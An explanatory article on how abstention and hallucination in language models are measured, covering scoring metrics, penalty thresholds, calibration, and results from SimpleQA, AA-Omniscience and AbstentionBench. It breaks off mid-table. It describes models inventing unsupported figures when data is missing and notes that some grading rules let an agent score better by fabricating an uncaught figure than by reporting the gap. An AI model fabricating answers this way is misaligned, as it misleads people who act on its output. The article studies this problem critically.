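# Evaluating abstention and uncertainty expression in language models

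## What abstention is and how it is scored

Abstention is a reply that gives no definite answer because the model lacks the knowledge or data for one. Language models usually generate a plausible answer whether or not they have the facts. Researchers study abstention mainly as a guard against hallucination, which is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. Abstention matters most when people act on answers without checking each one. In financial analysis, for example, a single wrong figure can end up in a valuation or a loan decision.

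Suppose an analyst gives a model an extract from a company's annual filing and asks for the operating margin, which is operating income divided by revenue. The extract gives revenue as $840 million, but the page with operating income is missing. The model could reply that the margin was 14.2%, on operating income of $119 million. The $119 million would be fabricated, and the reply would not warn the analyst. The model could also hedge, which means signaling doubt while still giving an answer, by replying that the margin was "probably around 14%". It could reply that it cannot calculate the margin because the extract does not contain operating income, or it could ask for the missing page.

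Declining and asking for the page both count as abstention, because neither gives the analyst a margin. Asking is usually more useful. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, argues that an abstention should lead to a search for more information instead of ending the conversation.

Researchers disagree about how to score a hedged answer. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions with one answer each. SimpleQA marks a wrong answer as wrong even when the model adds that it is not totally sure. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 datasets for testing abstention, defines abstention broadly enough to include "communicating uncertainty or caveats". So a wrong answer of "probably around 14%" could count as an error on SimpleQA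 and a successful abstention on AbstentionBench. For financial work, SimpleQA's stricter scoring seems better, because the 14% goes into the spreadsheet without the "probably".

### Reasons to abstain

A missing page is only one of several reasons why a model should hold back, and the right reply depends on the reason.

| Reason | Example | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fact | The 1987 revenue of a small firm, which is on record but which the model never learned | Admit not knowing, or look it up |
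| Missing data | An operating margin without operating income | Name the missing input and ask for it |
| False premise | Why a company cut its dividend, when in fact it raised it | Correct the premise |
| Ambiguous request | "Last year's margin", which could be gross, operating or net | Ask which one |
| Unknowable future | The closing share price on a date next year | Decline to state a price as fact; offer a forecast only as a forecast |

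Kirichenko and colleagues sort their datasets similarly. They separate questions with missing information from questions with no agreed answer by asking whether further details would make the question answerable. They also add subjective questions and stale ones, whose answers may have changed since the model was trained. They acknowledge that their categories overlap. For example, a request for "the latest margin" can be both ambiguous and stale.

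Unknown facts have to be tested for differently from the other reasons to abstain. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) distinguishes between questions that no system or person could answer from the given text and questions that a particular model would get wrong. A test designer can label a question with a missing input as unanswerable in advance, and the label holds for every model. The designer can't do this for the 1987 revenue, because one model may have learned the figure and another may not have. The only way to find out whether a model knows it is to make the model answer and check.

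Models also fail to abstain in different ways. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) describes these failures as answers to a different question from the one the user asked. If the question lacks necessary data, the model fills in the gap and answers as though the user had supplied it, and if the question has a false premise, the model treats it as true. The grading instructions in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) give the example "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?" and accept either a refusal or a reply that points out the mistake and answers a corrected question. A reply can therefore contain a lot of information and still count as abstention.

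There is little reason to expect a model that handles one kind of unanswerable question well to handle the others well. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) argues that a question with a missing quantity and a question nobody can answer call for the same behaviour but need not produce the same internal signal in the model. The models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested ranged from near-perfect abstention on one dataset of unknowns to almost none on a medical dataset.

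### Measures built from three counts

To score a model, a grader (a person, a program or another model) labels each reply as correct, wrong or abstained. Nearly every measure in the field comes from those three counts. For example, suppose two models each receive the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 35 | 10 |
| Abstained | 5 | 40 |
| Accuracy: correct ÷ all questions | 60% | 50% |
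| Coverage: (correct + wrong) ÷ all questions | 95% | 60% |
| Selective accuracy: correct ÷ (correct + wrong) | 63% | 83% |
| Hallucination rate: wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 87.5% | 20% |
| Net score: (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions, × 100 | 25 | 40 |

Model A does better than Model B on accuracy but worse on selective accuracy, hallucination rate and net score. Accuracy favours A because abstentions and errors both score zero, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. This also happens with real models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's o4-mini had higher accuracy on SimpleQA than GPT-5-mini, 20.6% to 16.0%, but answered 76.8% of the questions incorrectly, compared with 20.8% for GPT-5-mini.

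The other measures can also mislead. A model that answers one easy question correctly and abstains on the other 99 has a selective accuracy of 100%, so that figure means little without coverage. The hallucination rate in the table follows Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions from the firm Artificial Analysis. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. A model with 99 correct answers and one wrong one therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, though its users would rarely see a false statement. Kalai and colleagues use the same term for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would be 35% for A and 10% for B. A model that abstains on everything gets a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

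Papers use different names for these metrics. Wei and colleagues call selective accuracy "correct given attempted". In their survey, Wen and colleagues call it "reliable accuracy" and call the net score "effective reliability". Jackson and colleagues call their net score the Omniscience Index. They also have a fourth category for partly correct answers, such as 25 when the question asks for one decimal place and the correct answer is 24.8. These answers add nothing to the net score, but they count in the denominator of the hallucination rate, along with wrong answers and abstentions.

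These scores all depend on the grader. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies themselves and disagreed with their grading model on two. Kirichenko and colleagues used a grading model whose task was harder because it had to recognise many forms of abstention, and it matched human labels 88% of the time.

### When answering pays

The net score charges one point for an error, but nothing makes one point the right charge. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0, and an error cost L. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then answering earns on average

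p − (1 − p) × L.

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, that is, when p > L(1 − p). Collecting the terms in p gives p(1 + L) > L, and so

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).

This t is the correctness threshold. With no penalty, t is zero and the model should always guess. The net score has L = 1, so t = 50%. A penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. Kalai and colleagues show that a tester can create the same incentives without a penalty by scoring each error as 0 and each abstention as t. If an abstention scores 0.75, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, as under a penalty of 3.

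Which model is better depends on the penalty, L. Model A scores 60 − 35L and Model B scores 50 − 10L, so they tie at L = 0.4, where each scores 46. A smaller penalty favours A and a larger one favours B. The threshold at the tie is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%. This is also the share of A's extra answers that are right, since A answers 35 more questions than B and gets 10 more right and 25 more wrong. Those extra answers are worth having only to someone who would accept an answer with a 29% chance of being right.

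A model's total is positive only when its selective accuracy is above t. B's total therefore stays positive until L reaches 5, and A's until L reaches about 1.7. At a penalty of 9, where t is 90%, both score worse than a model that never answers. Wei and colleagues reported in 2024 that none of the models they evaluated on SimpleQA reached 90% selective accuracy.

Whoever will use the answers should choose L, based on the consequences of a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a made-up capacity limit for an elevator. In finance, the same wrong margin might waste a few minutes in a first draft but do much more harm in a published valuation.

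The engineer C. K. Chow set out this reasoning as the reject rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a pattern recognition paper reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow assigned the largest penalty to an error, a smaller one to a rejection and the smallest to a correct recognition. The system should reject a case when its chance of error exceeds a threshold. That threshold is how much worse a rejection is than a correct recognition, divided by how much worse an error is than a correct recognition. With the payoffs used above, it equals 1 / (1 + L). Chow's threshold is thus the highest chance of error a user will tolerate, and t is one minus that threshold.

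Chow also described how each further rejection tends to remove fewer errors. The first rejections remove the most because they fall on the most doubtful cases, and removing the last errors generally takes what Chow called "excessive rejection". Researchers now usually draw this trade-off as a risk-coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. They rank a model's answers by some measure of confidence and record the share that are wrong, first among all the answers and then again each time they drop the least confident ones. The curve plots this share, called risk (one minus selective accuracy), against coverage, the share of answers kept.

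Risk falls as coverage shrinks if the confidence measure is informative; otherwise, the risk-coverage curve is flat. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports a modest improvement. A small model was right on 49.6% of questions when it answered everything, and on 62% to 66%, depending on the confidence measure, when it answered only the half it was most confident about. A user can choose a point on the curve by fixing either risk or coverage. A bank might allow at most 2 wrong figures in 100 answers and accept whatever coverage results. If it has enough staff to handle a fifth of all requests by hand, it might instead fix coverage at 80% and look for the lowest risk at that level.

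Models A and B are each represented by a single point, which can be misleading. If A's 35 least confident answers were 25 wrong ones and 10 right ones, dropping them would give A the same results as B. The two models would then have the same ability and differ only in their confidence cut-off.

### Calibration, and why it is not enough

The discussion so far assumes that the probability of being right is known. In practice, a confidence estimate has to be used instead, and calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the model is right. If a model gives 50 answers with 80% confidence, 40 of them should be correct. If only 30 are, the model is overconfident. Kalai and colleagues, following the statistician A. P. Dawid, give the example of a weather forecaster. It should rain on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster predicts a 30% chance of rain.

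A calibrated model can still abstain badly. Suppose two models would each get 60 of 100 questions right if they answered all of them. The first gives every answer 60% confidence. The second gives 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% confidence to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated. If the penalty is 3, so that t is 75%, the first model abstains on every question and scores 0, while the second answers the 50 questions it rates at 90% and scores 45 − (3 × 5) = 30. If the penalty is 1, the first model scores 20 and the second scores 40.

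The uniform model does not rank its good answers above its bad ones, and selective answering depends on that ranking. Recalibration often does not improve the ranking. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) shows that adjusting confidence values while keeping their order does not fix ranking errors. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, recalibration brought the small model's confidence close to the true frequencies, yet about a third of its answers at half coverage were still wrong. A model can also be better at selective answering even though its calibration is worse. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three sizes of one model family, and the largest was the best at withholding its wrong answers despite its higher calibration error.

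A model may also have accurate confidence and still answer when that confidence is low. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly, attach 0% confidence to each answer, and have no calibration error. Its calibration would not help an analyst who reads only the answers.

### Abstaining on the right questions

The three counts show how often a model abstains but not whether it abstains on the right questions. Measuring that requires a label on each question for whether the filing contains the answer. Suppose 30 of the 100 questions ask for something the filing does not contain, and the replies divide as follows.

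| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 70 answerable questions: correct, wrong, abstained | 60, 9, 1 | 50, 4, 16 |
| 30 unanswerable questions: wrong, abstained | 26, 4 | 6, 24 |
| Abstention precision | 4 of 5 (80%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Abstention recall | 4 of 30 (13%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |

Abstention precision is the share of a model's abstentions that fell on questions it should have declined. Abstention recall is the share of questions it should have declined that it did decline. Model A has the better precision, but only because it hardly ever abstains. Recall also accounts for the 26 questions where it invented an answer instead of abstaining. Recall alone is just as easy to game, since a model that declines everything reaches 100%. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) therefore uses datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions, so that indiscriminate abstention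 is not rewarded.

Recall figures from different papers may not be comparable. Kirichenko and colleagues compute recall as in the table. Wen and colleagues also include wrong answers to answerable questions in the denominator, reasoning that the model should have declined those too. This lowers B's recall from 80% to 71%.

B's 16 abstentions on answerable questions look like over-abstention, which means declining questions the model could have answered correctly. Wen and colleagues would put the rate at 16 out of 70, or 23%. That probably overstates the problem, because B might have answered some of the 16 incorrectly. Abstaining was the right choice for this model in those cases, even though the filing contained the answer.

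### Four views on preventing invented answers

People who agree on these definitions still disagree about how to apply them. One view, which Kalai and colleagues defend, is that models guess because the main tests reward guessing, so those tests should penalise errors and tell the model the penalty. Another, closer to the work of Kirichenko and colleagues, is that evaluators should test abstention directly by giving a model questions with no available answer and checking whether it declines. A third view is that a confidence threshold outside the model should determine which answers are released, with the user setting that threshold from labelled examples of the actual job. The fourth is that no model will abstain reliably enough on its own, so safety has to come from the whole system around it, including the supply of source documents, automatic checks on figures and human review.

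## The case for penalising wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues trace invented answers to two stages of a model's development. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which leaves it with errors it can avoid only by abstaining. Later training could teach it to abstain, but developers evaluate that training with tests that give no credit for abstaining.

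### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a test that asks for the birthday of someone the model knows nothing about. A guess of "September 10" has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that guesses would score about 10 points, compared with zero for a model that abstains, but it would also make about 3,640 false statements.

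Kalai and colleagues prove that the same holds for any question, whatever the model believes about the answer. They assume a grader that gives 1 to a correct reply and 0 to everything else, including abstentions. Some reply other than an abstention must be correct. The model may not know which, but if the list of plausible replies is finite, at least one has some chance of being right and therefore a higher expected score than abstaining. The proof uses no facts about language models and would apply equally to a student in an exam.

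Kalai and colleagues examined ten evaluations from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025 to find out how common such grading is. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a grading model to mark replies to real user chats out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help solve the user's problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An invented answer can therefore outscore an abstention there too. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few hallucination tests will not help much, because a model that guesses less will still lose marks on all the other evaluations.

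This argument depends on developers acting on the scores, and Kalai and colleagues say they do when choosing training data, model designs and training methods. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because they did not train the same model under two scoring rules and compare the results. Developers have also reduced guessing while most tests still rewarded it. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51% at its max effort setting, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Accuracy rankings probably slow such improvements without preventing them.

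### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues explain why a model trained on error-free text would still produce errors, such as false birthdays, by comparing writing a text with judging whether one is valid. They divide all plausible texts into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. They define a yes-or-no test in which half the items are valid texts from the training data and half are errors picked at random from E. The test works with any language model, because a model gives every text a probability. A text counts as "judged valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

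Their theorem links the share of the model's own output that is wrong (err) to the share of test items it misjudges (err_iiv, for "is it valid"):

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces texts above the 1/|E| cut-off and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

The formula can be applied to a single birthday that never appears in the training text, leaving abstention aside for now. One date is valid and the other 364 are wrong. With no information favouring any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classifies all 365 dates as invalid. It is right about the 364 errors but wrong about the true date, which makes up half the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. With δ at zero, the theorem puts the error rate at at least 1 − 1/364, or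 99.7%. Guessing uniformly is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is consistent with this bound.

The proof treats texts above and below the cut-off separately. An error above the cut-off has a weight of 1/(2|E|) in the test, but the model produces it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so each error misclassified as valid adds at least twice as much to the model's output errors as to its test errors. Below the cut-off, the misclassified texts are valid ones. A calibrated model produces low-probability texts about as often as they occur in the training distribution. Each valid text below the cut-off has a probability of 1/|E| or less, so valid texts account for only a little of that output, at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must be errors.

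Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, and training tends to find such improvements. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large, so it does not contradict the theorem. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the same work, that such a model fails at the basic goal of pretraining, matching the distribution of the text.

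### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate how many facts a model will be missing, which the theorem does not specify. In a large sample, the share of items that appear exactly once is close to the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday, about 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be missing from the text.

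The model can't work out the missing birthdays. In Kalai and colleagues' proof, training doesn't depend on these dates, so we can treat them as if they were drawn at random afterwards. No method could then judge them better than chance. A calibrated model still answers such questions as often as the training text would, and nearly all of those answers are wrong. It should therefore hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

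The full result holds with at least 99% probability. Writing s for the share of training examples whose fact appears once, N for the number of training examples and |E| for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, it is

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

For birthdays |E| is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. The third depends heavily on the amount of data. With s at 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for 100 million examples and 8% for a million. For 10,000 examples it is below zero, so the formula guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that memorises every birthday it has seen and guesses evenly among all dates for everyone else. With 100 million examples it errs on at most about 20% of questions, so the 18% minimum could not be raised by much.

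Several assumptions limit what this says about real models:

- The facts are random and independent of one another, so nothing else in the text gives a clue.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The training text contains no errors.
- The questions asked later come from the same distribution as those in the training text, which Kalai and colleagues call unrealistic.

They expect higher error rates when the last three fail, but the first matters more for finance. A small firm's revenue may appear in only one filing, as a person's birthday may appear in only one obituary, but the revenue is not random, because the firm's staff numbers and industry narrow the range. A model could use them to give a figure of about the right size, which would still be fabricated and would be harder to spot than a wildly wrong one.

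The theory also needs a definition of error. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), by Kalai and Vempala, introduced the result about facts seen once, in a simpler setting without prompts or abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this setting has no notion of truth, so a model trained on Wikipedia "hallucinates" whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer theorem avoids this by letting E be any set of texts that someone counts as errors.

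Models also make errors for reasons other than having seen a fact only once. They rarely get country capitals wrong, as the theory would predict, because capitals appear many times in training text. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that references to books and articles also tend to appear many times, and models are notorious for inventing them. They suggest that a neural network is a less reliable store of titles than a database. Models also miscount letters. In the 2025 preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time, probably because models process text in chunks instead of letters.

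Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. The bound applies to a calibrated pretrained model, and later training can move the model away from calibration by teaching it to say "I don't know" where the training text would have given a date. Kalai and colleagues say a finished model should be poorly calibrated in this sense. Whether developers train it that way depends partly on what their tests reward.

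### Telling the model the penalty

If testers penalise wrong answers without stating the penalty in the prompt, the model has to guess how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues propose an "open rubric", a test prompt that states the marks for correct answers, errors and abstentions. For example, the prompt could state that a correct answer earns 1 mark and a wrong one loses 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be right. If there is no penalty, testers would tell the model to make its best guess. Testers can add these instructions to existing questions, so the main benchmarks could adopt open rubrics without new questions.

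An experiment in February 2026 compared ways of scoring to see which would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard. It used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. With the safeguard, a model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

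The table shows each model's average score per question without the safeguard and then with it.

| Model | Ordinary prompt, accuracy | Told there is no penalty | Told the penalty is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

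The safeguard lowers every model's accuracy under the ordinary prompt, but it removes far more wrong answers than right ones. When Kalai and colleagues scored the replies to that prompt with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Subtracting these scores from its accuracy gives its error rate, which fell from 44% to 14% of questions. For every 100 questions, the safeguard removed 7 right answers and 30 wrong ones. That is an improvement for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good, but an accuracy ranking counts only the loss of right answers.

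Under open rubrics, adding a safeguard raises every score, but the no-penalty condition uses a different safeguard. Abstaining cannot raise a score when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. GPT-5's rise from 0.50 to 0.51 in that condition therefore comes from having a second try. When the ordinary replies were scored with a penalty of 1, all four models also did better with the original safeguard, even though they had not been told about the penalty.

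The open rubric also means that a cautious model no longer has to score lower on accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.37 under the ordinary prompt and 0.46 when told to guess. Under the ordinary prompt, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost everything, while GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions. When both were told to guess, GPT-5-mini had the higher accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%.

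GPT-5-mini's extra answers also suggest that it had been abstaining on the right questions. When told to guess, it answered 98.5% of the questions instead of 36.8%, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. About 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of its answers under the ordinary prompt.

Scores were worse at higher penalties. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four frontier models scored below zero without the safeguard, even though the prompt stated the rule, so a model that never answered would have done better. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right, although its instructions were to answer only when it was more than 75% sure. A later section covers how far models adjust to a stated penalty.

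Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test with an ordinary prompt is closer to everyday use. This objection is weaker for a firm that builds its own tool. A bank could write the penalty into its valuation assistant's standing instructions once, and its analysts would never have to mention it. The objection still applies to general chatbots, where the model has to infer how serious an error would be, an ability that an open rubric does not test.

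### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers in a public ranking. Jackson and colleagues built its questions with an automated agent running on GPT-5, which drew facts from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including taxation, law and software. The agent rewrote questions that were ambiguous or made sense only next to the source text, and deleted those it could not repair. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The team also tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard, so the scores should not be read as error rates in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 may suit models from the same family.

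The models get no documents or search tools. The prompt requests only the answer and states that admitting to not knowing is better than answering incorrectly. The rubric is therefore only partly open, because the prompt ranks the outcomes but doesn't give the size of the penalty. A model that answers only when it is at least 90% sure follows the prompt, yet scores lower than one that answers when it is at least 55% sure.

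A grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in the original version, then labels each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. Numerical answers have to match the reference to its last significant figure, though the grader's instructions are inconsistent about this. Under them, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partly correct when the reference is 28 million, because it gives more detail than required. Such cases should have little effect on a ranking, but a finance team that copied the instructions would need to decide how to treat extra digits.

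The grading has no separate category for hedged answers. In one example from the instructions, a model says it doesn't know who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This is graded "not attempted", although Ginet is the right answer. A reply of "probably 14%" would count as an answer and get the same mark as "14%", so models gain nothing by marking an estimate as an estimate. Kalai and colleagues accept this criticism of their own scoring, which they call deliberately simple, and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess".

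### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* replaced the original version in October 2026 and dropped questions that had become too easy, leaving 3,000. Most models score lower on the new set, so the change of questions does not explain the improvement.

| | November 2025 | Version 1.1, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
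| Highest net score | Claude 4.1 Opus, 4.8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort), 67 |
| Highest accuracy | Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high effort), 39% | Claude Fable 5.2 (max effort), 79% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Claude 4.5 Haiku, 26% | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (high effort), 4% |

In the first round, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest (its hallucination rate). It was therefore wrong on about half of all questions, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku rarely guessed, but it answered only 16% of questions correctly and scored about −6. Within days, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes this mainly to better accuracy.

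Jackson and colleagues list as a limitation that a model could have come fourth by never answering, and suggest that a future version might cut the penalty to 0.5. But for a user who loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, having no answers would have been better than using any of the 33 models that scored below zero on these questions. The real weakness is that a model can score zero either by never answering or by answering everything and being right half the time. Publishing coverage next to the net score would distinguish the two. Never answering is also no longer a good strategy at this penalty, since the best model now scores 67.

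The gap between Claude Fable 5.2's published accuracy and net score implies that, at max effort, it gave wrong answers to about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions. It failed to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is about 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Claude Fable 5.2 is the most knowledgeable model on the test, and its net score is high despite this rate because there are few questions it can't answer correctly.

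Other leading models have very different hallucination rates, and a model's rate can also change with its effort setting, which controls how much it reasons before it answers. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at medium effort but 11% at high effort, the setting used for the launch results in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 4% at high effort. GPT-6 Astra's was 51% at max effort, on the questions used before version 1.1. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Fable 5.2 at max effort above Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort for general ability, although Fable 5.2's hallucination rate is about five times as high. General ability is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will abstain.

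A low hallucination rate is not enough either. In September 2026, before version 1.1, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate in Artificial Analysis' ranking, at 1%. Small models can do well here, according to OpenAI, because a model that knows no Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough.

### Which penalty to use

Under a penalty of 1, an answer is worth having if it is more likely right than wrong. Few users of financial figures would accept that standard, and Kalai and colleagues say that a 50% threshold does not suit every task. The choice of penalty can change which model ranks first. Fable 5.2 scores 67 at a penalty of 1 and would score 79 − (3 × 12) = 43 at a penalty of 3. At a penalty of 9 it would score −29, worse than a model that never answers. Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort would stay above zero at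 that penalty as long as it got more than half the questions right. These calculations assume that the models' answers stay the same, but either model might abstain more if the prompt stated the higher penalty. Even so, a bank choosing a model for published valuations should recalculate the ranking with its own penalty, which requires only each model's accuracy and share of wrong answers.

Artificial Analysis has also brought hallucination into its headline ranking, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations, gives 10% of the weight to AA-Omniscience accuracy and another 5% to the hallucination rate, counted in reverse. This penalises guessing, but it can also lower the score of an already accurate model when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose Fable 5.2 correctly answered one more question in every 100 instead of abstaining. Its accuracy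 would rise from 79% to 80%, adding 0.10 points to the index. But its 12 wrong answers would now be out of 20 questions it didn't answer correctly, instead of 21, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, subtracting 0.14 points. Its index score would fall slightly even though it made no more errors. The net score would rise from 67 to 68.

Some work calls for a much harsher rule. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from the company Harvey, in which AI agents produce documents for 120 private tasks across 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges mark each document against a list of criteria, and the score is the share of judges who pass it on every criterion. Since version 1.1, Artificial Analysis also checks the work against the task's source documents, and a single material hallucination reduces the score for the task to zero. A client would treat a valuation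 report containing a made-up number in much the same way.

However, the rule does not reward abstention. Suppose one of the criteria requires a figure from a document that is missing. An agent that leaves the figure out and explains why fails that criterion and so scores zero, the same as an agent that invents the figure and gets caught. An agent that invents the figure without being caught may score full marks. Guessing is therefore the better strategy in this case until the criteria give credit for reporting that the document is missing.

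## The case for testing with questions that cannot be answered

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a recorded answer. The test can therefore show whether a model abstains when it doesn't know a fact, but not whether it detects that a question lacks necessary information, rests on a false premise or has two possible meanings. A model could do well on AA-Omniscience and still calculate an operating margin from a filing that doesn't give operating income.

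Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) show in *Abstain-R1* what a test without unanswerable questions can miss. They trained several versions of a small model and left unanswerable questions out of one version's training. A test made only of answerable questions would have ranked that version first. It got 67.5% of them right and declined 0.5%, compared with 57.2% and 20.4% for the version with the full training. But it abstained on only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 68.1% for the fully trained version.

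### From reading tests to AbstentionBench

An early test of this kind is SQuAD 2.0 (2018), a reading test in which the passage does not answer some of the questions. One passage describes events that the University of Chicago holds every January and every May, and the question is what it holds every February. Later datasets covered other reasons to abstain, such as false premises and maths problems with missing numbers. Most covered only one reason, and researchers detected abstentions in different ways, so the scores were hard to compare.

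Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta built AbstentionBench to bring these tests together under one grader. They searched 183 papers, shortlisted 82 datasets and kept 17. They then made three more from existing maths and science tests, for a total of 20. The datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, as well as answerable ones.

The three new datasets pair answerable questions with unanswerable ones. Kirichenko and colleagues looked for problems that give some background before the final question, kept each original as the answerable version, and deleted everything before the final question to make the unanswerable one. In one resulting problem, the model must find how fast the top of a sliding ladder is moving when it is 3 metres above the ground, without being given the ladder's length or the speed of its foot. They did the same with a medical dataset, removing all the information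 about the patient.

The grader is a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which classifies each final answer as an abstention or not. Its instructions define abstention broadly, to include a reply that answers each possible reading of an ambiguous question and an approximate answer with a warning that the tested model's information may be out of date. In a check against human labels, the grader caught 83% of the abstentions and was right about 86% of the replies it marked as abstentions. GPT-4o was stricter in the same role, catching 77% of the abstentions and being right about 96% of the replies it marked.

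The grading prompt includes a label for whether the model should have declined the question, with a warning that the label may be wrong. The grader may follow this label in borderline cases, which would inflate both precision and recall. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) uses the same prompt, so the problem may also affect newer results.

### What AbstentionBench found

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The best model on average, Qwen 2.5 32B, abstained on 71% of the questions it should have declined. Size made almost no difference. Llama 3.1 abstained on 66% of them with 8 billion parameters, 64% with 70 billion and 68% with 405 billion.

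Performance depended much more on the reason for abstaining. The smallest Llama model declined 95% of stale questions, 82% of those with an unclear intent and 79% of those with no known answer. It declined only 69% of questions with missing context and 53% of those with a false premise. These two weaknesses matter most for someone working from company filings, because a page may be missing or a colleague may have misremembered whether a dividend rose or fell.

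Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of steps before they answer, with the ordinary models they were built from.

| | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
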